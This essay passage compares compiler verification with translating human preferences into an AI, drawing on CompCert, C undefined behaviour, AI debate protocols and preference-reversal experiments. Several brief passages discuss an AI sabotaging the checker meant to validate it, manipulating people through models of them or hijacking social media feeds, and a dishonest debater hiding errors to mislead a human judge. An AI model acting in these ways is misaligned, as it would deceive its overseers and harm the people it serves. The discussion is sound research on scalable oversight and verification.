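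Translation validation could catch this attack, because the compiled password program accepts a password that its source would reject. But if someone compiles the validator with the corrupted compiler, the compiler could sabotage the validator too. There would be a similar risk if the AI receiving human preferences also built the tools for checking the transfer. Using that AI to search for proofs is safe only if it can't control the proof checker or the computer that runs the checker.

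### Are specifications getting cheaper too?

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that its researchers, working with the formal methods company Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Work of this kind used to take experts years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, more than 4,000 times the length of the whole CompCert development that Leroy described.

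The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it large amounts of random data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 of the project's test programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system.

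This specification is short, and almost the same one works for every library, because nobody wants software to crash. It does not cover what each library is for, so an image library that turned every photograph into a black square could meet it. The project therefore shows that proofs have become much easier to produce, but it gives little evidence about how hard it is to specify what a particular piece of software should do.

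Research on translating mathematics suggests that stating things correctly is still difficult. *ITPEval* (2026) tested how well language models translate theorem statements from other proof systems into Lean. An automatic test showed that 174 of the 322 translations that passed the benchmark's basic checks, or 54 percent, meant the same as a reference version. Some of the others may also have been right, since the test can miss equivalent statements. In 16 cases, it showed only that the reference implied the translation and not the reverse, so these translations may have been weaker than the originals. All the source statements were already in formal languages, which should have made the task easier than translating from English.

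An original in ordinary language may not be precise enough to translate. In *Relative formalization in Isabelle/HOL of a result in inverse problems* (2026), an AI system formalised a recent mathematical paper. The researcher had it translate the main theorem first and then froze the wording, so that the system could not make its task easier by changing what it had to prove. The translation still needed one revision, because the original paper was unclear about what it meant by a "Lipschitz domain" (a region whose boundary is not too jagged), and a result it cited used the term in a different sense. Two other AI models also checked the translations.

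*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a more systematic set of checks. One AI translates the formal statement back into plain English without seeing any explanatory comments, and a judge decides whether the result matches the original. A separate check looks for vacuous proofs, such as a proof of a statement whose conditions can never be met. These methods probably also make specifications easier to produce, but they work because there is an original statement to compare with. If Nesov was right that people would not recognise their own preference, translating a formal preference back into English and asking them whether it was theirs would not do much to show whether the formal version was correct.

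### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and frequent contributor to LessWrong, asked Nesov how someone who had extracted a set of preferences would know they were the right ones. A subtle bug in the theory or the code might have corrupted them.

Nesov replied that he did not expect anyone to extract preferences in an explicit form, so people would never be able to review them. He wanted to specify a system that would act on the right preferences once it was in an environment that contained the necessary information. People would have to understand the system's construction well, probably with the help of simple examples. They could not debug it on a mass of incomprehensible data, because by the time it was processing that data, they might already have had to give up control of it.

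In compiler terms, Nesov was giving up on translation validation and returning to a proof about the translator. His system resembles an interpreter, which carries out the source's instructions directly. It produces no target to compare with the source, so people have to establish beforehand that the interpreter works. But his reason for ruling out inspection applies mainly to humans, since a validator can compare two programs that nobody understands. If the system did store a preference explicitly at some stage, a validator could in principle check it against the human original, given a semantics for both.

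Wei Dai then asked what a simple example would be, and whether it might be the preferences of a hydrogen atom, a DNA molecule or a microbe. Nesov said he had no idea, and that an atom might be no simpler than a person, since closer study keeps revealing more detail. He thought the examples should come from a closed world, such as a computer simulation with no connection to the outside. Wei Dai had wanted some assurance that people could verify the method on examples they understood before they had to rely on it without checking, and wasn't sure whether Nesov had given it.

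Researchers could partly test the method on simulated agents by giving an agent a known preference and checking whether the method finds it. This would probably expose many bugs in the code. It would be weaker evidence about the theory, because a method might work on every agent with designed preferences and still fail on humans, whose preferences nobody designed. Similarly, a formal proof can show that the code follows the theory, but any mistake in the theory of preference will also be in the theorem.

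One way to look for mistakes in a theory of preference is to compare its results with those of another. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) treats every translator as a component that will sometimes fail, and uses checks and independent routes to the same answer to limit the damage. Similarly, two groups could develop separate theories of preference and apply them to the same person. If the results differed, at least one theory would be wrong. Agreement would be encouraging, but both groups might have made the same mistake, as can also happen when compilers are compared with one another.

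### Can humans be left out of the specification?

In 2026, a formal verification engineer argued on LessWrong that an AI's specification might not need to mention humans at all. Formal verification most often goes wrong in complicated specifications, and humans are like very old, badly documented software. The engineer's solution comes from "end-to-end" proofs, which cover several layers of a system at once.

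Suppose programmers prove that a C program meets some goal. The proof depends on a long, complicated definition of C, which could contain mistakes. Suppose they also prove the compiler correct. Let C(p) be the set of behaviours that the definition of C allows for a program p, and let M(c) be the set of behaviours that machine code c can have. The notation A ⊆ B means that everything in set A is also in set B.

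```
M(compile(p)) ⊆ C(p)      the compiler is correct
C(p) ⊆ Goal               the program meets the goal
M(compile(p)) ⊆ Goal      so the machine code meets the goal
```

The last line doesn't mention the definition of C. If that definition contains a mistake, either one of the first two proofs will fail or the mistake will make no difference to the goal. People therefore no longer have to trust the definition, but they still have to trust the description of the machine. Extending the proofs to another layer can remove the need to trust that description too. For example, anyone trying to connect CompCert's proof to a proof of the assembler would have found the missing size limit.

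The engineer suggested that the same could apply to models of humans. A future AI might build detailed models of people because those models helped it achieve some simpler goal. If it could prove that they helped, nobody would need to trust the models or include them in the specification.

The first step needs evidence as well as proof, because whether a model of humans fits real people is a question of fact. A compiler and a definition of C, by contrast, are both formal objects, so a proof can connect them. The engineer acknowledged that humans differ from programming languages because they evolved, and hoped that formally verified AI scientists might compensate for that difference. But a proof that such a scientist reasons correctly would still rest on assumptions about its observations, and those assumptions would become part of the trusted base.

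The larger difficulty is the goal, which remains in the last line of the proof however many layers the proof covers. If the goal does not mention humans, the proof protects them only if their welfare happens to follow from the goal. An AI could have an excellent model of people and use it to manipulate them. The engineer raised a related worry that an AI whose first task is to learn what people want might take over their social media feeds to provoke informative reactions. If the goal does mention human preference, the builders again need a definition of it that they can trust. The engineer accepted that people might not be clever enough to write a goal that avoids complex models of humans, and promised an example in a later essay.

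For Nesov's proposal, end-to-end proofs could still remove much from the trusted base, including any format in which the AI stores preferences and any intermediate languages used in the translation. They could not remove the semantics of human preference, because his proposal makes that preference the goal.

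## When is it enough to check the parts?

In the 2010 thread *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, Nesov argued that, with well-specified languages, translating individual operations "makes the problem modular", so people can deal with one operation at a time. He added that this approach is optional. Whether it works depends on how the meaning of a whole relates to the meanings of its parts, and it sometimes fails even for programs.

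### What compositionality requires

A semantics is compositional if the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how they are combined. For an operation "op" that joins two parts, there must be a fixed function F such that, for all a and b:

```
meaning(a op b) = F( meaning(a), meaning(b) )
```

When the operation is a sum, F is ordinary addition. An equivalent test is whether replacing a part with another that has the same meaning ever changes the meaning of the whole. For example, 2 + 3 and 5 have the same value, and so do (2 + 3) × 4 and 5 × 4.

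Now let T(e) be the meaning of the translation of e, decoded as in Morris's square. The translator is correct if T(e) always equals meaning(e). Beyond the simplest expressions, the provers need only show that T obeys the same rule for each operation:

```
T(a op b) = F( T(a), T(b) )
```

If the translation is correct for a and for b, the right-hand sides of the two rules are equal, so the translation is also correct for a op b. As with the stack machine, it follows by induction that the translation is correct for every program. A language with twelve operations therefore needs only twelve such proofs, plus those for the simplest expressions.

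Not every language has this property. Suppose we add an operation called "length", which counts the symbols in an expression as written. The expressions 2 + 3 and 5 have the same value, but length(2 + 3) is 3 and length(5) is 1, so length can't be computed from the value alone.

We could repair this by letting the meaning of an expression include its text. The semantics would be compositional again, but a translator that had to preserve these meanings could no longer replace 2 + 3 with 5, or change anything else. Any semantics becomes compositional if we put enough into the meanings, so we would learn little from finding that human preference has a compositional semantics of some kind. To build a translator, we need a semantics with a manageable number of operations, and with meanings that leave out enough for a very different machine to share them.

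### Parts that come from elsewhere

Programmers usually divide a program into files and compile each one separately. A tool called a linker then joins the results to libraries that other people have compiled, perhaps from other languages. Patterson and Ahmed (2019), in *The Next 700 Compiler Correctness Theorems*, point out that the classic theorems, from Morris's to the original one for CompCert, cover only whole programs, so they do not apply to the way people normally use compilers.

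A compiler can be correct for whole programs and still produce parts that fail when combined with another compiler's output. Patterson and Ahmed mention a compiler that turns true into false and false into true. It is correct as long as it also swaps the two branches of every conditional. Suppose a heating program has one file that checks whether a room is too hot and another that turns off the boiler if the answer is true. If this compiler translates both files, the boiler goes off when it should. If it translates only the first file and an ordinary compiler translates the second, a hot room produces "false" and the boiler stays on, even though both compilers are correct for whole programs.

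CompCert had this problem in practice. Users could always compile files separately, which Leroy called convenient for testing, but he acknowledged that the proof did not cover it. In 2016, Kang and colleagues extended the proof to separate compilation. Patterson and Ahmed report that this work revealed bugs in CompCert, including one that appeared only under separate compilation.

A theorem about parts has to specify what people may link them with. Patterson and Ahmed compare several verified compilers on this point. The compiler that Perconti and Ahmed described in 2014 is the most permissive of those below.

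| Compiler | What its output may be linked with | What users must understand, besides the two languages and how linking works |
|---|---|---|
| Original CompCert | Nothing | Nothing more |
| SepCompCert, now part of CompCert | Output of the same compiler | Very little more |
| Pilsner | Any code that provably matches some source code | The definition of "matches" |
| Compositional CompCert | Code in any language that shares CompCert's model of memory | The rules by which languages interact |
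| Perconti and Ahmed's compiler | Any target code of a suitable type, even if the source language could not express what it does | A combined language that contains all the others |

These theorems all guarantee that when a compiled part is linked with other machine code, the result does only what the source part could do if it were joined to something equivalent to that machine code. If the other code comes from the same compiler, the equivalent is its source. But a library might provide something that the source language cannot express, such as random numbers. Whoever proves the theorem then has to devise a setting in which combining the source part with that library makes sense.

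A translated preference would be one of these difficult parts. An AI would combine it with abilities that no human has, such as running a thousand copies of itself. Before the builders could claim that the preference had survived, they would have to define what a human preference means when combined with those abilities, and they could not learn this by watching a human. There could also be simpler mistakes. For example, the part that holds the preference might give better outcomes lower scores, while the planner looks for high scores.

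Patterson and Ahmed also describe a way to make such a theorem true but useless. The people proving it could define "joining the source part to machine code" as compiling the source part and then linking it. The theorem would hold, but to know what it guaranteed, people would have to read and trust the compiler. Similarly, if someone defined what a person would want with superhuman abilities as whatever the finished AI pursues, every translation would be perfect by definition.

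### Who decides what counts as correct?

Bowman (2025) argues in *The Ethical Compiler* that the choice among these theorems depends on what programmers value, so technical work cannot settle it. A programmer who writes only self-contained programs and does not care about security may need no more than the whole-program theorem. One who writes encryption software may need it to take the same time whatever the secret key is, and a compiler that makes the time depend on the key is incorrect for that purpose. Bowman bases the argument on the philosopher David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

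One of Bowman's examples comes from D’Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*. A program handles a password in four steps:

```
read the password into memory
compute a hash of the password
overwrite the password with zeros
return the hash
```

A hash is a kind of fingerprint from which it is hard to work out the original. The programmer included the third step so that the password would not stay in memory. But nothing reads that memory again, so an optimising compiler deletes the step. Several formal proofs show that this optimisation, called dead store elimination, is correct, and GCC applies it by default whenever optimisation is on. The compiled program returns the right hash but leaves the password in memory, where an attacker might find it through a flaw elsewhere in the software.

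The proofs are correct, but they use an idealised machine in which a function's local variables cease to exist when the function ends. In a real computer, the numbers they held stay in memory until something overwrites them. The two versions of the program differ only in what they leave in memory, which the semantics does not include.

Timing can cause the same problem. In another example from D'Silva and colleagues, a programmer makes both branches of a conditional do the same amount of arithmetic, so that the running time doesn't reveal which branch the program took. One branch calculates the same thing three times, and the compiler changes it to do so only once. The results stay the same, but anyone who can time the program precisely may now learn something about the secret.

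Whether two programs "do the same thing" depends on what the observer can see. D'Silva and colleagues compare a program that sets x to 5 and y to x + 1 with one that sets x to 3 and y to x + 3. Both end with y equal to 6, so an observer who sees only the final value of y cannot tell them apart, but an observer who sees x can. Every correctness theorem assumes an observer, and D'Silva and colleagues note that the literature usually leaves the choice of observer implicit.

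Looking for the missing property afterwards may be impractical. *Securing a Compiler Transformation* (Deng and Namjoshi, 2016) studies the removal of useless writes to memory. Checking that a removal is correct takes time that grows only moderately with the size of the program. Checking whether it has created a new leak is much harder. The problem is PSPACE-hard even for programs with finitely many states, so computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists. For programs in general, it is undecidable. Deng and Namjoshi avoided this check by designing a version of the optimisation that they proved never adds a leak. They also found several other optimisations for which correctness is enough to guarantee security.

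Programmers already use workarounds to stop compilers from deleting these erasures. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, by Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, surveys these techniques, and Microsoft supplies a special function for the purpose. Bowman thinks a proper solution has two parts. The semantics must include leftover memory, or nobody can express the requirement. Programmers must also be able to mark the writes that matter to them, because a compiler cannot determine which ones those are from the program alone.

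A semantics for human preference could have the same kind of gap. Suppose it records only which outcomes a person would choose. When an AI can already predict whether someone will give permission, asking before it acts doesn't change the outcome. A translation could therefore drop the asking and still count as faithful, although many people would mind. Nesov's rough definition is finer, since it compares what two agents believe should be done or thought in each state of mind. But a finer semantics also rules out more translations, as the example of "length" showed.

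Bowman also has a rule against inferring what ought to be from what is, which seems to rule out Nesov's whole project of obtaining a preference from facts about how a person works. Nesov could reply that a preference in his sense is itself a fact about a person, and that building an AI around it is a separate decision. That reply seems sound, but it leaves open who should be the observer and decide which differences between the person and the AI count. Under Bowman's approach, one can at least ask the programmers which differences count.

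### Does value have parts?

Philosophers have asked a related question about the things people value, rather than the parts of programs. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. In his main example, awareness of a beautiful object has great value, although the object and the awareness each have little value on their own. He also thought that punishing a crime might make the whole less bad, even though the punishment is a second evil.

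Moore held that a part keeps its own value in every whole it belongs to, but Jonathan Dancy argued in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that this value can change, and that a reason for acting in one situation may be a reason against acting in another. The pleasure an act would give someone usually counts in its favour, but not when the pleasure is a torturer's. If this view, known as holism, is right, no list of good and bad features with fixed weights can describe what people value.

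It does not follow that values have no compositional semantics, because the rule for combining parts need not be addition. Take a person who wants shoes only in order to wear them. The value of l left shoes and r right shoes is the number of complete pairs, which is the smaller of the two numbers:

```
value(l, r) = min(l, r)

value(0, 0) = 0     value(1, 0) = 0
value(0, 1) = 0     value(1, 1) = 1
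```

Each shoe is worthless alone, but a left and right pair is worth 1. If we take the meaning of a part to be its value on its own, the semantics is not compositional, because a left shoe and no shoe have the same value, yet swapping one for the other changes the total value for somebody who has a right shoe. The semantics becomes compositional if the meaning of a part is how many left shoes and how many right shoes it contains, because we can add up each kind and then apply the rule for pairs.

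No choice of weights would turn this into a sum. Suppose that f(l) + g(r) ranked every collection of shoes correctly. A single left shoe is no better than no shoes, so f(1) = f(0). Likewise, g(1) = g(0). But then f(1) + g(1) = f(0) + g(0), which would make a pair no better than no shoes.

Decision theorists use gambles to state what additive utility requires. Imagine one coin toss that gives the person either a pair or nothing, and another that gives either a left shoe or a right shoe. Both offer a 50 percent chance of a left shoe and a 50 percent chance of a right one. Someone with additive utility must be indifferent between the two, while the person in the example prefers the first. The general condition, additive independence, is that only the chances of getting each good matter, and never which goods come together. For the two coin tosses, it gives this equation for all l and r:

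```
u(l, r) + u(0, 0) = u(l, 0) + u(0, r)
```

Subtracting u(0, 0) from both sides leaves u(l, r) as a function of l plus a function of r, so the condition is sufficient for additive utility as well as necessary.

Moore and Dancy are therefore less of a problem for Nesov than they may seem. A compiler can translate a program that computes min(l, r) one operation at a time, without any information about what shoes are worth. Nesov was talking about operations of that sort, inside whatever mechanism produces human preference. Holism is a bigger problem for anyone who tries to discover a preference by asking about goods separately. The person in the example would truthfully answer that a left shoe is worth nothing and so is a right shoe.

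A follower of Dancy could object that no finite set of rules, let alone one as simple as min, describes how reasons combine. If so, a proof about values would need a new case for every new situation. One reply is that people judge new situations with finite brains, so some finite mechanism must be at work. But that mechanism may operate through neurons, whose firing need not correspond to anything we would recognise as a reason. The translation might then be modular at a level where nobody knows how to say what it preserves.

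### When every step looks sound

Checking the parts also becomes unreliable when there are too many to check. Researchers have run into this problem with AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. One breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to challenge, and they continue until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to decide. If a false claim always depends on a false part, and an honest debater can find that part, the judge needs to examine very little of the argument.

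Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested this in 2020 with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct what they called an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that neither side can locate.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater claims it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without making progress toward finding the factors. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and almost every claim the judge might check will be true.

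Barnes and Christiano did not think this argument would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They worried more about arguments on physics problems, including one about icebergs, that they could not distinguish from honest ones. In their recipe for such arguments, the debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024. In that case at least one claim is almost certainly false, but the debater does not know which.

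Honest arguments can be just as long, and one error can ruin them too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 steps when it was less than half finished. An honest debater may also know the answer from experience or intuition, and have to construct an unfamiliar step-by-step argument for the judge.

Compositionality still holds for obfuscated arguments, since the conclusion would be true if every step were sound. But the judge sees only a few steps, and the others may be unsound. A compiler proof avoids this problem by covering every kind of step in advance, but nobody has a list of the kinds of step that an argument about icebergs might contain.

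### Checking a sample of the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side does not have to find the error. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction, and the size of the reward depends on how far off Bob was.

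Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent probability of being true. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he will probably be off by about 1 point. Alice knows there is an error somewhere, but she can't use it to her advantage without finding it.

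Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, on average over many questions, Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's reward small without using much more computation than she does. This holds only if she presents a few subclaims at a time, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

An honest prover can also lose with a correct argument. Bob can attack the argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its subclaims. Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If the probability of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the probability of error in the conclusion must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. When the only available arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects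 the claim. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, and three of the co-authors later found and fixed the error.

Those three and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice declares which of her subclaims are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or challenge one of the subclaims.

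Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 research papers support some assumption because 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 papers are mislabelled. A random pick from the 66 will find one of them about a quarter of the time. If Alice had said 50 instead of 66, a single mislabelled paper could make her conclusion false. A random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that paper, so Bob can reject the argument without checking any papers.

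The advantage grows when the debate has several rounds. If each of three rounds splits a claim into 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. If each step is as stable as in the example with 66 papers, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so a few hundred repetitions will almost certainly expose it. This guarantee applies to each question separately. Honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

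Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can question but not look inside. In compiler verification, by contrast, the provers read the translator's rules. Getting better results from debate would require some knowledge of how human judgements work, which Nesov's translator would also need.

People could check a translated preference by comparing a sample of the AI's value judgements with their own. Even if nearly all of these matched, the result would be reassuring only if the preference as a whole were not very sensitive to the rest. Holism gives some reason to expect that it would be sensitive. For example, whether a patient consented can make the difference between a good operation and an assault, however many other features of the case the AI has judged correctly. People also cannot exchange their preference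 for a less sensitive one in the way that a debater can look for a less sensitive argument for the same claim.

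## What happens when the source language is underspecified?

A translation can be faithful only to what the source means, and sometimes the source may not mean anything definite. The programming language C has had such gaps for decades, many of them deliberate, and the behaviour of C compilers shows what a correct translator may do with them.

### Three kinds of gap in C

The C standard leaves results open in three ways. When behaviour is unspecified, the compiler may choose among several results, and its makers don't have to document the choice. For f() + g(), for example, it may call either function first. Implementation-defined behaviour also leaves the choice to the compiler, but its makers must document it, as with the result of shifting a negative number's binary digits to the right. The standard places no requirements on undefined behaviour, such as dividing by zero or adding 1 to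 the largest value that a signed integer (a whole number that may be negative) can hold.

Some of these gaps exist because processors differ. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of shifting the 32-bit number 1 left by 32 places, which produces 0 on ARM processors and 1 on x86. A uniform rule would force compilers for one of them to add extra instructions to many shifts. C instead makes programmers responsible for avoiding such shifts and lets compilers assume that they have.

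### How an overflow check disappears

Signed integers in C usually run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. On most processors, adding 1 to the largest wraps round to the smallest. A programmer who knows this might check for overflow as follows:

```
if (x + 1 > x)
    continue with x + 1
else
    report an overflow
```

For every x below the maximum, the test is true. At the maximum, the programmer expects x + 1 to wrap around to a negative number, which would make the test false and cause the program to report an overflow.

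The compiler has to match the source only where the source's behaviour is defined:

```
x < 2,147,483,647:   x + 1 > x is true,    so the target must treat it as true
x = 2,147,483,647:   x + 1 is undefined,   so the target may do anything
```

Replacing the whole test with "true" satisfies both lines. The compiler can then delete the "else" branch, which will never run. This removes the check in the one case the programmer wrote it for. The compiler is still correct under the standard, and a proof of semantic preservation would succeed.

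This works only because the overflow has no value at all. Suppose C let the compiler choose any integer as the result of an overflowing addition. No signed integer is greater than 2,147,483,647, so the test would be false at the maximum whichever integer the compiler chose, and the compiler would have to keep the test. *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses this argument to explain why LLVM has a special result called "poison". Poison is not a number, and most calculations that use it also give poison.

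Wang and colleagues tried a similar check, x + 100 < x, on twelve well-known compilers. Eight of them removed it, and a version of GCC from 2001 already did. Programmers can keep the check by giving GCC an option that makes signed overflow wrap around, though the compiled code may be slower. This option changes the program's semantics but not its text, so deleting the check becomes a compiler bug.

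### How much software relies on undefined behaviour?

To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues imagined a dialect, C*, that works the way many programmers think C works. In C*, for instance, overflow always wraps round. They called code "unstable" if a compiler could change or remove it under the rules of C but not under those of C*. Their tool, Stack, simplifies a program first without exploiting undefined behaviour and then again while exploiting it. Code that it can simplify only the second time is probably unstable.

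Between July 2012 and March 2013, the researchers ran Stack on operating systems, databases and other widely used software. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs, 32 of them in the Linux kernel. The researchers also ran it on Debian, a version of Linux, and found apparently unstable code in 3,471 of the 8,575 packages that contained C or C++. Nobody confirmed all of these by hand, and some will be redundant checks that a compiler can safely remove. In the database Postgres, though, only 4 of Stack's 68 reports were harmless in this way.

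One Postgres bug involved dividing −2^63 by −1. The result, 2^63, is one more than a 64-bit signed integer can hold. The developers assumed it would wrap around and checked for this after the division. But on common 64-bit processors the division itself stops the program before the check can run, so anyone who could send a query could crash the server. The developers had tried this division in 2006 and concluded that it "seemed OK", probably because they used a 32-bit machine. Their fix also relied on undefined overflow, and it worked only because none of the compilers in the study removed it.

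The programmers in these cases knew what they wanted, and their intention was clear enough in C*, but the compiler was translating C. A translator of preferences could go wrong in the same way if its semantics left gaps where people had definite wishes.

### What do experts think C means?

Programmers could avoid such mistakes if they could find out exactly what C permits. Memarian, Matthiesen and colleagues, in *Into the Depths of C*, examined how C handles memory and pointers, which are values that hold the addresses of other values. They drew up 85 questions and wrote 196 test programs. For 39 of the questions, the official standard was unclear. For 27, it was unclear what programmers and compilers did in practice, and for 27, practice differed significantly from the standard.

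One test program by Memarian and colleagues has two variables, x and y. The pointer q holds the address of y, and p holds the address just after x. If the computer stores y immediately after x, the two addresses are identical. The program writes 11 to that address through p and then reads it back through each pointer. When they compiled it with GCC, the program read 11 through p but 2, the old value of y, through q. GCC had treated a pointer made from x as unable to change y. The C standards committee had ruled that compilers may take account of where a pointer came from, which makes writing through p undefined.

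In 2015, the researchers also surveyed people who work with C and received 323 responses. They asked whether a program can compare the addresses of two separate objects to see which is larger. The standard forbids this, but 191 respondents said it would work in normal compilers, and 101 knew of real code that relied on it. The researchers also asked what happens when a program reads a variable it has never set. The most common answer, from 139 respondents, was undefined behaviour, while 112 expected an arbitrary value that stays the same on every read. Another 21 thought the value might change between reads, and 42 thought any calculation using it would be unpredictable.

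Most of these respondents reported experience with systems programming in C, 64 had worked on compiler internals, and eight had sat on a C or C++ standards committee. But they were volunteers, and the researchers had picked some of the most contentious issues, so the survey does not show that experts disagree about C in general. Memarian and colleagues considered the standard a reasonable starting point for many other parts of the language.

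### When one compiler uses two meanings

Lee and colleagues found that some of LLVM's optimisations relied on incompatible meanings of its internal language, even though LLVM's developers control that language. One conflict was over what happens when a program branches on a condition that is poison. Some optimisations assumed that the program could take either branch, while others assumed that its behaviour was undefined.

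An optimisation called loop unswitching moves a test out of a loop, so that the program performs it only once:

```
before:                    after:
while (c) {                if (c2) { while (c) { A } }
    if (c2) { A }          else    { while (c) { B } }
    else    { B }
}
```

If c is false from the start, the original program never tests c2, but the optimised one does. Suppose c2 is poison. If testing poison were undefined behaviour, the optimisation would have made a harmless program undefined. The optimisation is correct only if the program may take either branch when it tests poison. Either branch is harmless here because neither loop does anything when c is false.

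Another optimisation, global value numbering, looks for variables with equal values and uses one in place of another:

```
before:                    after:
t = x + 1                  t = x + 1
if (t == y) {              if (t == y) {
    w = x + 1                  use(y)
    use(w)                 }
}
```

Suppose y is poison but x is an ordinary number. If testing poison could send the program down either branch, the original might enter the "if" and use x, whereas the new version would use poison. This optimisation is correct only if testing poison is undefined behaviour, because the original program then has no meaning to preserve. Each optimisation is correct under its own reading, but LLVM could apply both to the same program and produce wrong code.

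Lee and colleagues proposed making a branch on poison undefined and adding an instruction called "freeze" that turns poison into an arbitrary but fixed value. Loop unswitching would freeze the condition before testing it. They also wanted to remove "undef", the older kind of undefined value that makes it unsafe for LLVM to replace x × 2 with x + x. Their prototype changed 578 lines of LLVM and altered the speed of programs in a standard benchmark by at most 1.6 percent.

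Getting the change into a working compiler took much longer. *Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR* (Lobo, McIver and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers removed 302 uses of undef from LLVM over five years, or 58 percent of the total. Most of what remains comes from reading memory that the program has never set, and removing it requires further additions to the language. Alive2 still finds 136 incorrect translations in LLVM's test suite, 25 of which would become correct if undef were removed.

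All this partly supports rwallace's charge that nothing is well specified. Clight is a counterexample, but the charge is a fair warning about languages in everyday use, even when their designers can change the rules and have strong reasons to agree on them. LLVM's history also suggests that people can make a specification more precise if they are willing to spend years on it.

### Unknown meanings and missing meanings

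Nesov could accept everything said so far about C, because he thinks human preference is unknown rather than undefined. A program might calculate the digit of π in position 10^100 and print "yes" if it is a 7 and "no" otherwise. Nobody knows which it will print, but the language's semantics determines the output on an idealised machine with enough memory. A compiler can translate this program faithfully even if its developers never learn the answer.

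If a C program adds 1 to the largest signed integer and prints the result, the C standard places no requirements on what the program does. Even someone with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of the standard couldn't say what it should print.

Nesov's argument depends on the distinction between a meaning the translator doesn't know, which can still be preserved, as compilers show, and a meaning the source doesn't have, which can't. The definition of refinement makes the problem worse because it counts every target as correct where the source is undefined. If human preference didn't determine the answer to some question about the future, an AI could settle the question in any way, and a proof that it had preserved human preference would still be valid. The answer would depend on whoever built the translator, or on an accident of how it worked, and nothing in the proof would show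 that anyone had made a choice.

### Do people have a preference to find?

Psychologists have found cases in which people's preferences seem to depend on how someone asks about them. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of gambles like this one:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
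|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Risky | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which gamble in each pair they would rather play. Later they considered the gambles one at a time and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the risky gamble every time they had chosen the safe one. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the risky gamble but putting a higher price on the safe one, was much less common, so carelessness alone cannot explain the result.

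Suppose a student chooses the safe gamble but prices it at $4 and the risky one at $6. The two answers imply opposite rankings:

```
from the choice:   safe is better than risky
from the prices:   risky is worth $6, safe is worth $4, and $6 is better than $4,
                   so risky is better than safe
```

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people use different mental processes to choose between gambles and to price them. When setting a price, people start from the amount they could win and usually adjust it down too little, which makes the gamble with the big prize look more valuable. A translator that inferred preferences from choices would therefore build a different AI from one that inferred them from prices, even if both read their evidence correctly.

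The experiment is evidence that people don't form some preferences until they are asked about them. But Nesov never claimed that people's answers reveal their preference in his sense. A student who saw the contradiction might decide on reflection that one of the answers was a mistake, or that the gambles were about equally good. The second conclusion would be a definite result, because an AI could then pick either gamble without going against the student's preference.

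Reflection would settle the matter only if different ways of reflecting led to the same ranking. If a student would reach the same ranking whether they started from the odds or the prizes, and whichever friend they talked to, it makes sense to say that the ranking was there all along. If the ranking depended on how the student reflected, "what the student would want on full reflection" would have no single meaning until someone chose a way of reflecting. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it recorded only what people said under ordinary conditions. But it puts some burden on Nesov to give a reason for expecting reflection to converge, especially on questions that matter more than a few dollars and that no human has faced before.

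### Written rules for AI models

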